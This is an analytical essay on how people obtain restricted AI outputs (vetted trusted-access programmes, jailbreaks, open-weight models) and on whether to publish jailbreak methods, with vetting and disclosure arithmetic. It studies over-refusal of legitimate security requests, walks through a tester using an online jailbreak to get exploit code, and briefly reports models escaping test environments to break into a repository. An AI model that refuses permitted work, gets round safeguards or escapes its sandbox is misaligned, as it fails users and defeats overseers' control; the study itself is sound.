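# Security Research and the Spread of Dangerous AI Capabilities: Who Should Obtain Restricted Outputs, and Who Should Learn How Safeguards Fail

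## Restricted outputs and the three ways people obtain them

A restricted output is something an AI model can produce but its developer has set it to refuse or block, usually because it could help someone do serious harm. Examples include working code that breaks into a computer system and practical help with a dangerous pathogen. Many of these outputs are dual use, meaning useful for both protection and attack. For instance, a security team that wants to know how bad a flaw is will often write a "proof of concept", a short program that demonstrates it. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) noted that such programs help teams understand and fix vulnerabilities. An intruder could use the same program to attack.

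Each developer decides which outputs to restrict, so one company may block what another allows. Anthropic published an unusually detailed list for Claude Fable 5, a model with strong cybersecurity skills that it released in June 2026. The list prohibits ransomware, other malware and the sabotage of power or water systems, because attackers gain far more from them than defenders do. Anthropic also aims to block everything in a "high-risk dual use" category, which covers the daily work of many security professionals: breaking into systems under contract, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), and finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss. It allows many requests in a lower-risk category, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, but blocks a large fraction of them. Debugging, patching and log analysis count as benign.

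A safeguard is any measure that keeps restricted outputs from users, and developers use several because each one sometimes fails. Refusal training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. A classifier is a separate AI system that checks requests or outputs during the conversation and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Account checks limit who can use the model, and monitoring searches past use for patterns of misuse, which may expose a user whose requests each looked innocent. Classifiers sometimes allow harmful content and sometimes block harmless content. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, a "safety margin" that it made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A larger margin lets fewer dangerous requests through but blocks more requests from honest users.

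A jailbreak gets a model to bypass its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks a single behaviour, while a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of restricted requests and is therefore much more worrying. Some jailbreaks reach only the safety margin, where the blocked answers were unlikely to hurt anyone. Anthropic wrote at the end of June 2026 that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but that probably no model can be made fully resistant to jailbreaks, so it tries to keep them narrow or very expensive to produce. This is a developer's account of its own product, and outside observers have been harsher about the field as a whole. The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026) described years in which researchers found a new loophole whenever a company closed the last one.

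### Permission, a jailbreak, or another model

The first way to obtain a restricted output is to ask the developer for permission. Under an arrangement called trusted access, the developer unlocks some restricted outputs for vetted users, meaning people or organisations whose identity and purpose it has checked. For example, Claude Mythos 5 is built on the same underlying model as Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards. Anthropic released it only to a small number of trusted partners, who use it for defensive security work under a programme named Project Glasswing. Anthropic had already limited an earlier Mythos model to selected organisations in April 2026. The Star reported that OpenAI then said it would share similar technology with only a limited group of partners.

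Jailbreaking a model requires no one's approval. Finding a jailbreak may take skill and many attempts, but using a published one can take little skill and few attempts. However, the developer still runs the model, so it can notice the technique, block it and investigate the accounts that used it.

Third, a user whom one model refuses can bypass its developer by turning to a model with weaker safeguards or to an open-weight model. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, so its developer can't recall it or enforce its safeguards. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier argued that this route makes the other two matter much less. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had just released Kimi K3, a free and open model that he considers a rival to the best American ones, and he put the remaining American lead at a few months.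 Open-weight models can still come with refusal training. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's open-weight Llama-3.3-70B refused 6.6% of requests from a cyber-defence competition. Schneier therefore slightly overstates the problem when he writes that a model like Kimi K3 cannot have guardrails, although its developer can't stop a determined user from training them away.

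How much a jailbreak matters depends heavily on this third route, because its capability gain is what it lets someone do beyond what they could already do with tools open to them. Amazon researchers used a jailbreak to get one exploit demonstration from Fable 5. Anthropic tested whether other models could produce the same demonstration and reported that every one it tried could, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the jailbreak got past a real safeguard but gave an attacker almost no new capability.

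Cisco Talos, the threat-research arm of a company that sells security products, sees it as unfair that attackers can pick a model that does not refuse while most defenders can't. Defenders can also download open-weight models for free, but according to Campbell and colleagues, their organisations' constraints steer them towards safety-trained models.

### When research is also proliferation

Proliferation is the spread of a capability to people who did not have it before. Security research is work that finds out how a system fails so that somebody can repair or defend it. The first term describes an effect and the second a purpose, so a single act can be both. A researcher may post a working jailbreak to get a safeguard fixed, and may succeed, but the post may also enable some readers to do things they couldn't do before. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and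 Dafoe, 2020) starts from this tension, that one publication can help both people who want to misuse a technology and people who want to prevent the misuse. Neither label settles whether the researcher should have published the jailbreak. Even trusted access is a form of proliferation, since it deliberately gives people capabilities they did not have.

Suppose a company pays a penetration tester to break into its systems and explain how she did it. Her signed contract lists the systems she may attack. She finds a flaw in one of them and asks a model for code to exploit it. The model refuses, and refuses again when she mentions the contract. She then finds a jailbreak online and uses it to get the code.

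Her request is normal for her trade. Anthropic acknowledges that legitimate and harmful cases in this category differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. But a model cannot inspect a contract, and an intruder can type the same sentence she did. The company therefore expects to block such requests until it has better controls for limiting access to known good actors.

Mentioning the contract may even have made a refusal more likely. Campbell and colleagues collected 2,390 requests that student teams had made while defending live systems against professional attackers in a sanctioned American competition. All the requests were legitimate, but the three models tested refused 12.2% of them. The rate was 21.8% when the student had stated some form of authorisation and 11.6% otherwise. Students may have mentioned authorisation mostly when making sensitive requests, so the researchers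 reworded the refused requests to remove the mention of authorisation. The refusal rate for that set of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, so the wording seems to cause at least part of the effect. The models date from 2024, and the study counted vague or watered-down answers as refusals, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a tester would be refused today. There is still reason to be suspicious of stated authorisation, because attackers do falsely claim to be security researchers.

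In the terms above, she obtained a restricted output by jailbreak. Her client had authorised her to attack its systems, but the developer was not a party to that contract and never agreed to supply the code. Whether a capability spread depends on what she could do before. If she could have written the exploit by hand or got it from a weaker model, she gained almost no capability and the jailbreak only saved her time. If she couldn't, this was proliferation, though to someone with a good use for it.

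The tester's work on her client's systems was security research, but running another person's jailbreak was not, because it taught nobody anything about the model. Whoever posted the jailbreak may well have been doing research, but the same post will also help the next reader, who may have no client contract. If the jailbreak is universal, the tester, who needed one piece of code, can now also obtain a whole range of outputs that her job never required.

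### The vocabulary of disclosure

People in software security have argued for decades about what to do with knowledge of this kind, and most of the terms come from that debate. Full disclosure means publishing the details of a flaw immediately, without waiting for a fix. Schneier defended it in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007). He wrote that researchers at first reported flaws privately, and software companies ignored them. When researchers then announced that flaws existed but withheld the details, the companies dismissed the flaws as theoretical. According to Schneier, companies made repairs only once researchers published everything, because a flaw mostly hurts a company's customers and publicity makes it hurt the company as well.

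Coordinated disclosure means first telling the people who can fix a flaw, then publishing it after a fix or an agreed deadline. The period of silence in between is called the embargo. CERT/CC, an American centre that has long handled vulnerability reports, warns in *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* that a leak becomes more likely with each added party and each added week, and that if one person can find a flaw, somebody else can too. Schneier thought the practice was a good idea, but only if full disclosure remained available as a threat. Without that threat, he thought, companies would go back to ignoring reports of flaws.

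For years people called this second practice "responsible disclosure", and many still do. Some researchers object that the term prejudges the debate. Dino Dai Zovi, a vulnerability researcher, told Computerworld that it implied anything other than Microsoft's strict definition was irresponsible. Microsoft dropped the term in 2010. In the company's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), Katie Moussouris, who then worked there, called "responsible" subjective and quoted a colleague in the field who found it "too loaded". CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes a vendor who protests that publishing without a patch is irresponsible and a finder who replies that taking so long to write one is irresponsible too. According to *Responsible Disclosure Is Wrong* (Caudill, 2015), the person who coined the phrase later preferred "coordinated". Microsoft's change was mostly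 one of name, although it added a rule that details might be published before a patch if attacks had already begun.

The older phrase entered AI in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually coherent text. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI cited the danger of fake news, impersonation and spam, withheld the full model, and released a much smaller one as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". In May it began releasing larger versions in stages and sharing the largest ones with selected partners. Critics also drew on computer security. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that withholding was futile, and one of them told Shevlane and Dafoe that software researchers often delay disclosure for only about a month. By the time of OpenAI's interim report, the company knew of five other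 groups that had replicated the complete model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a newsletter item from DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI released the full version nine months after the first announcement, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far but could not be aware of every threat. The episode can't settle whether the caution was needless or helped prevent misuse. Anthropic handled Mythos in much the same way in 2026, giving selected partners access first and releasing a safeguarded public version later.

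The terms borrowed from software security fitted GPT-2 rather badly. An embargo on a software flaw gives developers time to write a patch, but no patch could make the public less ready to believe fluent text. For this reason, Shevlane and Dafoe warned against assuming that openness protects people as often in AI as it does in software. Jailbreaks are more like software flaws, since a developer can receive a report and change a classifier. However, Anthropic notes that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks.

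The penetration tester's case raises two questions that people tend to argue as if they were one: whether she should have had the code, and whether the method that got it for her should have been online for anyone to learn. The two are connected in her case because she looked for a jailbreak only after the model refused her request. The more defenders can obtain by permission, the less a published jailbreak helps them, but it still helps an intruder who would never pass the vetting as much as before. Permission was still patchy in July 2026, when OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* reported that the vetted programmes and guardrails were impeding legitimate defenders. Even generous permission would not meet the needs of people who build and test safeguards, because they want to know how a safeguard failed and can't learn that from access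 to exploit code.

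## Giving restricted outputs to vetted users

The penetration tester looked for a jailbreak when the model refused her, but she could also have applied for permission. In February 2026 OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber for people in her position. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, it began with an automated identity check for individuals and a limited partnership arrangement for organisations. In April OpenAI widened the programme and added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model that refuses less security work. In May it launched Daybreak, a larger security product that CyberScoop described as a more open path than Anthropic's tightly restricted Mythos. The Trusted Access rules still determine who gets into Daybreak and what they may do there.

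### From application to suspension

Individuals and organisations apply separately. Some will apply right after a model refuses their request. In an example OpenAI published, the default version of GPT-5.5 blocked a request meant to check that a fix had worked, then showed the user where to apply.

According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, a help article from June 2026, the company may ask about an applicant's organisation, its security skills, the tasks it wants help with and the account it will use. OpenAI then considers identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Approval is not automatic, and paying is not enough to get the most permissive model. OpenAI's application form also includes a contract that organisations must accept and a notice to expect a government ID check.

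A successful applicant's access depends on the tier. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the two tiers in place since August 2026. Daybreak Blue gives access to OpenAI's general models without the separate system that screens security requests. OpenAI recommends it to most defenders, for work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red gives access to models that OpenAI has trained specifically for security, and it covers exploit writing and authorised attacks on a client's systems, so the tester would need this tier.

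OpenAI released its newest Red model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reported that only a select group of approved Red customers would have it at first, with the rest to follow over the following weeks. OpenAI was also letting more Blue members test Astra, its most capable general model, for defensive work. The latest membership count, published on 3 September in OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), was thousands of defenders across 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces. OpenAI did not say how many of them have Red.

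Approved members may still only test systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not steal credentials, spread malware, break into anything without authorisation, share their login or resell access. The June rules also barred members from using the models in products and services for outside customers. In August, OpenAI relaxed this rule for approved security firms such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike, which can now use the models in their products and client work. Clients still don't get the model itself, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). The tester could therefore use Red on her client's systems but couldn't give her client the login.

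OpenAI monitors how members use the models, and members must report any misuse they suspect. The contract lets OpenAI suspend or end access "in its sole discretion", without a refund. False information on the application counts as a serious breach. If someone misuses a member's login and a third party claims damages, the member must cover OpenAI's costs, and the usual cap on the member's liability does not apply.

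### Refusals before and after approval

To measure how much each tier unlocks, OpenAI wrote a set of advanced security requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack, bypassing a login or gaining higher privileges on a machine, and counted how often each model responded.

| Model and access | Share of advanced requests answered |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, general release | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
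| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier Red model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red model of August 2026 | 95.0% |

A penetration tester with Blue would have been stuck almost as often as a member of the public using the general release. Blue removes the screening system but keeps the model's own refusal training, which evidently accounts for nearly all the refusals on this test. The first Red model in the table still refused or failed to complete more than two in five requests, and OpenAI says security researchers had complained about its persistent refusals.

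OpenAI designed this test itself and filled it with work that Blue is not meant for, so the 98% refusal rate does not apply to Blue members' ordinary jobs. A high score also carries a risk, because the test counts answers and an attacker who got hold of a Red account would receive the same answers as its owner.

Campbell and colleagues found a refusal rate of 12.2% among student defenders. This is compatible with OpenAI's much higher figures because the students were mostly protecting systems, while OpenAI picked requests close to offensive security work. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models, but the only rates it gave were OpenAI's.

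None of this shows how often approved members get refusals in their normal work. Measuring that would require sampling members' real requests, having experts judge which were legitimate, and counting the refusals. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that some security researchers told TechCrunch that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. Without such a study, their complaint is hard to assess fully. OpenAI's own 2% figure supports it for offensive testing, but there is no comparable evidence for code review or log analysis.

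In August, the main benefit of Red access was a model that refused less. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat the general model on some exploit-writing tests but did worse at finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributed to its shorter reports. On a harder exploit test at the standard length, the general model did best. By November, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Cyber outperformed Astra on most security tasks, even when Astra did not refuse. According to Shao, researchers using GPT-6 Cyber wrote working exploits for more than five times as many Linux flaws as a July study had with GPT-5.6 Sol. If these results hold up outside OpenAI, a wrongly admitted Red member now gets a model that is stronger as well as one that refuses less, so OpenAI has more reason to be careful about whom it admits.

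### Anthropic's split between Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic separates its users by product, with Fable 5 for everyone and the less restricted Mythos 5 for selected partners. The two share an underlying model, so a defender who gets a refusal from Fable 5 can't conclude that the model is unable to do the task, and a partner using Mythos 5 may be getting the output that the defender was refused.

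After Fable 5 returned from its suspension in June 2026, Anthropic published the four categories that its classifiers use to sort security requests.

| Category | Further examples | Why it falls there | Fable 5's intended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Hiding malware from antivirus tools; moving stolen data out of a network | Attackers gain far more than defenders, or the possible harm is very high | Block everything |
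| High-risk dual use | Gaining higher privileges; escaping from a virtual machine | Normal professional work that imitates an attack | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Testing encryption protocols; finding flaws that other tools already find | Use leans towards defence | Allow many requests, block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Taking malware apart to study it; responding to a break-in | Little or no chance of abuse | Allow, apart from mistakes |

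These are statements of intent. The table does not record how often the classifiers put a request in the right category.

The boundary between the first two categories is not entirely clear. Anthropic admits that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, including hiding from detection tools, but says it bans them because they cause so much harm and appear so often in real attacks. OpenAI's help article lists investigating detection evasion among the work that trusted access may cover. A professional who tests whether a company's security systems detect attacks could therefore qualify at OpenAI for something that Fable 5's rules prohibit outright.

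Vulnerability finding belongs to the high-risk category, and the limit on it changes over time. Once many widely available models can find a given flaw, Anthropic considers it beneficial for Fable 5 to find it too. A restricted request can therefore become allowed because a competitor released a better model.

Anthropic claims that identity and authorisation separate legitimate from harmful work in the high-risk category. This is convincing for a single request. An intruder can type the same words as a tester, so a better classifier would not help, and the developer must either refuse both or find out who they are. This is the best argument for a trusted access programme.

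The claim is weaker over a longer period, because the two people behave differently. The tester stays on the systems in her contract, writes a report and stops on the agreed date, while the intruder moves to other systems without permission, takes data and hides the traces. A developer that watches an account for weeks can notice some of this without knowing the user's name, but by then the model may already have supplied the code.

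Identity and authorisation also need different checks. A developer can verify a tester's identity once, but her authorisation changes with every client. OpenAI describes using identity checks, monitoring and legal attestations, which are formal promises by the member, but doesn't mention inspecting the contract for each job. It seems to rely largely on the member's word for authorisation, the half of Anthropic's test that matters most to the target system's owner.

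### Application or invitation

In April 2026, about 40 organisations were getting access to Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, while OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. Anthropic limited access because it considered its model too good at finding and exploiting flaws for a wide release. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity.

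A developer with 40 partners can know each of them, agree with them on what they will do and notice when something looks odd. It will admit few attackers, but it will mostly choose organisations it has already heard of. An open application process gives a chance to good researchers whom nobody at the company knows, but also to attackers, who can read the criteria and write applications to fit them.

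OpenAI's scheme is less open than Matin's remark suggests. The company says it wants to use objective criteria. A passport check is nearly objective, but two reasonable reviewers could disagree about an applicant's ability to strengthen the ecosystem. With GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI again began with a small group it had selected itself. A third programme, Google's Fairwind, lets vetted defenders use the company's leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, without cyber guardrails. In practice, all three companies select who can use the most dangerous capabilities, though OpenAI has given more people access to less dangerous ones.

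Biology has a comparable arrangement that predates Trusted Access for Cyber. In its system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, OpenAI announced a Life Science Research Special Access Program, which was to give vetted customers in areas such as biodefence a less restricted version of the model. The case for vetting by institution is stronger in biology than in security. Serious work with pathogens normally takes place in laboratories that already have safety officers and rules, so a developer can check more than a name, whereas many capable security researchers work alone. Mistakes in biology are also likely to do more harm, because protecting people against a new pathogen takes longer than patching a software flaw, which a company can often do after someone exploits it.

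### Does vetting find the right people?

An ID check establishes who someone is. People who have given their real names are easier to ban or prosecute, which deters some criminals from applying. But people with bad intentions can also pass an ID check, and an honest employee can turn dishonest after approval. In its current application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI says it expects these measures to reduce the risk of misuse in combination with its other safeguards, but not to prevent all misuse.

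An example with invented numbers shows the effect of imperfect vetting. Suppose 20,000 people apply, of whom 200 (1%) are attackers and 19,800 are defenders, and the vetting rejects 90% of the attackers and 10% of the defenders.

| | Applied | Admitted | Turned away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 200 | 20 | 180 |
| Defenders | 19,800 | 17,820 | 1,980 |

The programme's membership looks very safe, because only about one member in 900 is an attacker. But 11 of every 12 people turned away are defenders. Defenders vastly outnumber attackers among the applicants, so even a low error rate means that many are wrongly rejected. Halving the number of attackers who apply would barely change the number of defenders turned away.

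Compared with admitting everyone, vetting turns away 11 defenders for each attacker it stops (1,980 ÷ 180). Compared with admitting no one, it gains 891 defenders for each attacker it lets in (17,820 ÷ 20). With these numbers, vetting is the best of the three policies if the harm one attacker does with the model outweighs the good done by 11 defenders but not the good done by 891. If the harm is below that range, the developer should open the model to all applicants, and if it is above, the developer should close the programme.

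Whether to give vetted users access depends on the output. If an attacker could get the same exploit from another model, admitting her does almost no extra harm, and vetting mostly inconveniences defenders. For help with a pathogen that could start a pandemic, the harm from admitting an attacker could easily exceed the good that 891 legitimate users would do. Tiers therefore make sense, and a single rule for all restricted outputs would be a mistake.

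Stricter vetting turns away many more defenders for each extra attacker it stops. If the developer raised its standards until it rejected 99% of the attackers and 30% of the defenders, it would admit only 2 attackers but turn away 5,940 defenders. Stopping those 18 extra attackers would mean turning away 3,960 more defenders, or 220 for each attacker, compared with 11 before.

The arithmetic also treats everyone in a group as alike, which probably makes vetting look more effective than it is. An amateur with a false name will tend to fail, while a state-backed group with a genuine-looking consultancy, or an insider at a respected security firm, will tend to pass. The 20 attackers who get through could well be responsible for most of the harm that all 200 would have done. Defenders with no employer, no company website and papers from an unfamiliar country will find it harder to prove a good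 purpose, so they are more likely to be rejected. OpenAI's descriptions of the programme don't say how many attackers are accepted or how many defenders are rejected, so nobody outside the company can put real numbers in the table.

Monitoring gives the developer another chance to catch attackers who passed vetting. It also has to cover the model's own behavior, because modern security models work as agents. They carry out long series of actions on their own and may leave their permitted systems without the user wanting them to, which vetting the user can't prevent. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models escaped from test environments and broke into part of a large online code repository. OpenAI has said that GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved.

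OpenAI now urges members to run agents in isolated environments and to use a mode that reviews risky actions before the agent takes them. In *GPT‑6 Cyber*, OpenAI says it trained the new model to stay within the scope that researchers set. The training included a simulation of the summer break-in, according to The Vanguard USA's summary of a CyberScoop report. These are the developer's claims about its own model, but they concern a real gap, because checking an honest tester's identity does not show what her agent will do unsupervised.

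### Who gets left out

Andrew O'Shei, a developer who teaches at Université Paris 8, thinks this kind of gating favours the rich. In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (O'Shei, 2026), he accepts that it gives large companies a useful head start. But those companies depend on open-source software, and the volunteers who maintain it have no corporate security budget. He argues that their projects will still have to withstand equivalent models once these become widely available.

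Individuals as well as companies can apply to OpenAI for access. In September it committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support, which it wants defenders to use within six months. It will prioritise groups including water utilities, local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers, starting in the United States. Smaller organisations can also hire one of the approved security firms. OpenAI is also using some of its own computing power to search open-source code for flaws. With GPT-6 Cyber it found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser and built working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI had told the software's owners about all of these and that the owners had patched them.

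This is a better answer than O'Shei's short post allows for, because a maintainer can benefit from the model without joining the programme. But the $1 billion commitment doesn't show how much small defenders have received, and much of it is access whose price OpenAI sets. When OpenAI does the searching, it also decides which projects get help. A volunteer who maintains an obscure but widely used library may be no better off.

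Foreign defenders have had less reassurance. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* names users at NATO's communications agency, the European Union's cyber agency, national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, and a Ukrainian ministry. The Polish team used the models to help find six flaws in widely used router software, which the vendor then fixed. The programme is therefore open to some foreigners, but every organisation named is a public body in or allied with the West, so a freelance researcher in Lagos or Jakarta can't infer much from the list about her own chances of getting access.

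### Who decides who counts as a defender

UC Today's *What Is OpenAI Trusted Access for Cyber?* raises the concern that if a company's best defensive tool is available only through a verification programme, its security starts to depend on the provider's access rules and future plans. Under OpenAI's contract, a hospital or bank that builds its defences around Daybreak could lose access at OpenAI's sole discretion, perhaps in the middle of an attack, and the published addendum gives it no way to appeal.

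Even governments have to accept the company's definition. In April, OpenAI was not yet offering GPT-5.4-Cyber to American government agencies. Its later terms for a government version allow defensive work for an approved mission and prohibit offensive operations. Many people will agree with this limit, though it is striking that a private company sets it for a state.

I think developers' decisions about who receives restricted outputs need outside scrutiny. The usual argument for leaving these decisions to the developer is that somebody has to make them, and the developer knows the model best and can see how people use it. That makes the developer well placed to run the checks, but it doesn't justify unlimited discretion. Competition helps a little, because a defender whom OpenAI rejects can try Google or Anthropic, but I don't find that enough either.

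A developer could keep the final decision and still publish how many applicants it rejects, tell those applicants why, and let someone outside the company hear their appeals.

### Stolen accounts and clients' secrets

Anyone who logs in to a vetted user's account can get restricted outputs, so an attacker who can't pass the checks may steal an account, buy access from a dishonest employee or persuade a careless colleague to share a password. Each additional vetted user gives attackers one more account to go after, and security firms are already attractive targets.

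OpenAI has required individual members to use hardware security keys since 1 September 2026. Users need these small physical devices to sign in, so a stolen password is no longer enough. OpenAI added more identity and account checks with GPT-6 Cyber, and the model contacts OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour. A key does much less against an employee who sells access or an intruder who already controls the tester's computer. The contract makes members responsible for everything that happens under their login, which gives them a reason to be careful but does not undo an attack.

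The more closely OpenAI watches for such misuse, the more it learns about its members' clients. A penetration tester's conversations with a model may include a client's source code, network layout and unfixed flaws. The client agreed to show the tester this material but may not have agreed to let OpenAI keep it. Anyone who broke into a store of these conversations would learn ways to break into many companies.

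Some business customers avoid the problem through Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI does not store their requests or the model's answers. Trusted access does not include this by default. Help Net Security reported in April that the more permissive models might come with limits on Zero Data Retention, especially when customers reach them through another company's platform, where OpenAI can see less about who is asking and why. Members can opt out of having OpenAI train models on their data, but the company can still store it.

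This problem is hard to avoid because OpenAI can't search for patterns of misuse in records it doesn't have. It could shorten the storage period, limit which staff can read the records, or let members remove clients' names before sending anything. Each change would lower the risk to clients, but some would make misuse harder to spot. A tester whose client forbids outside storage may have to do without the most permissive models, even though she would have passed the vetting.

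## Who reads a published attack method, and what each reader gains

A developer can check who receives its restricted outputs, but nobody checks who reads a public post. When the penetration tester found a jailbreak online, the same page was open to engineers at the affected company, researchers who study safeguards, and criminals. The engineers could use it to repair a classifier. A skilled criminal who already had a similar method gained nothing, but an unskilled one may have gained a method he could never have worked out himself. The page's danger therefore depended on who read it as well as what it contained.

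Biosecurity researchers faced this problem earlier. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) compares two populations of attackers. If the attackers are few and sophisticated, scientists can share easily discovered findings widely, because those attackers already know them or soon will. Publishing even an easy finding can be risky when attackers are many and unskilled, since a lot of them would never have discovered it on their own.

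### What attackers gain and what defenders gain

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their 2020 framework to estimate whether publishing a piece of research helps attackers or defenders more. It covers only deliberate misuse and protection against it. Publication also speeds up science and lets outsiders see what laboratories are doing, so a finding may still be worth publishing even if the framework suggests it would help attackers more.

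The framework first considers whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway. They might discover it themselves, hear of it from other attackers, or read it in another researcher's publication. Researchers often appeal to this last possibility, but Shevlane and Dafoe want them to leave it out of the decision, because if everyone reasons that someone else will publish soon, everyone publishes. A researcher should instead ask which decision she would want the whole field to make. This rule is sensible for a field, but it can overstate the effect of one post, since staying silent today prevents only a day of misuse if another group will publish tomorrow.

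Attackers must also notice and understand a published method before they can use it, and they may need equipment or skills that the text doesn't supply. They can use a working prompt by doing little more than copying it, but they can do almost nothing with a table of failure rates. Defensive knowledge can help attackers too, because they have a better chance of avoiding a detection system if they know how it works.

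Together, these two factors mean that publication most helps people who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone." Who falls in this zone depends on what the researcher releases. Ready-made code extends it to people with very little skill, whereas a deep scientific insight mostly helps experts who had nearly reached it themselves.

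The same two tests apply to defenders, since a warning is of little use to people who already knew about the danger or can't act on it. The framework adds three factors that apply only to defence.

Academic incentives may limit how many more people work on a solution after an attack is published, although researchers often assume that exposing a weakness will attract people to repair it. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) examined surveys of the field and found that attack work is often more common and more publicly rewarded than defence work, which reviewers tend to hold to a higher standard. The paper does not recommend less attack research, but its finding suggests that a new jailbreak could lead to several more jailbreak papers before anyone builds a better safeguard.

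Another factor is whether an effective solution exists. Programmers can often patch a software flaw within weeks, and the patch removes it completely, but for some viruses every attempt at a vaccine has failed. Shevlane and Dafoe's starkest example is 1960s research on uranium enrichment, where a centrifuge design would have helped a country build a bomb but would not have helped its neighbour build a better bunker.

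Even a good solution may be hard to spread. A website's owner can protect every visitor with one change. In 2003, a computer security researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from a single ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master-key systems, which people find useful, and replace the locks by hand in buildings all over the world. The researcher had followed the publishing habits of computer security in a field where repairs were much slower, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility.

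Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would be bad for security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws. Their main reason was that AI can imitate people and so exploit ordinary social habits. For example, criminals had used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. The "vulnerability" was people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody would want to patch. Software that detects fake voices might help, but a phone company would have to monitor calls to use it, and attackers can train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe also expected that the defenders would in some cases be large technology companies, which could probably have discovered the important insights without the published research.

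This conclusion doesn't fully apply to jailbreaks, which are closer to software flaws. If a model runs on the company's own servers, one repair protects everyone, but it can't reach downloaded copies of an open-weight model. Opinions differ on how quickly companies can make such repairs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, whereas Google has said that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines.

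### A sum over groups of readers

The framework has no numbers in it, but a simple sum captures most of it. For each group of readers, multiply four things:

people reached × share who lacked the method × share able to use it × effect per person

For defenders, the effect is a benefit. For attackers it is a harm, which grows every day until a fix is in place.

Suppose a researcher has found a jailbreak that works on several companies' models and is considering four audiences for it. All the numbers below are invented. One point equals the damage one attacker does with the method in a day, and the benefits use the same unit.

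| Audience | Defenders: reached × lacked it × able × benefit each | Total benefit | Attackers: reached × lacked it × able | New attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The affected developer she knows best | 20 × 100% × 50% × 30 | 300 | 0.1 × 100% × 100% | 0.1 |
| All affected developers and government evaluators | 200 × 80% × 50% × 10 | 800 | 1 × 100% × 100% | 1 |
| Readers of a paper without prompts | 2,000 × 80% × 25% × 4 | 1,600 | 1,000 × 80% × 5% | 40 |
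| Readers of a public post with a working prompt | 7,000 × 80% × 25% × 2 | 2,800 | 2,500 × 80% × 50% | 1,000 |

The 0.1 in the first row is a one-in-ten chance that the report leaks to one attacker. The last two rows count only public readers, so an engineer who repairs the model after seeing the post is counted in the first two. There are many public readers, but most can do little to help, so their benefit per person is low. The post reaches 2.5 times as many attackers as the paper but newly enables 25 times as many, because half of the attackers who lacked the method can copy the post's working prompt, while only 5% can rebuild it from the paper.

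Subtracting the harm from the benefit shows what telling each audience adds, compared with not telling it.

| Audience | Fix after 30 days | Fix after 1 day | Fix after 1 day, one misuse could be catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The affected developer she knows best | +297 | +300 | +299,900 |
| All affected developers and government evaluators | +770 | +799 | +799,000 |
| Readers of a paper without prompts | +400 | +1,560 | −38,400 |
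| Readers of a public post with a working prompt | −27,200 | +1,800 | −997,200 |

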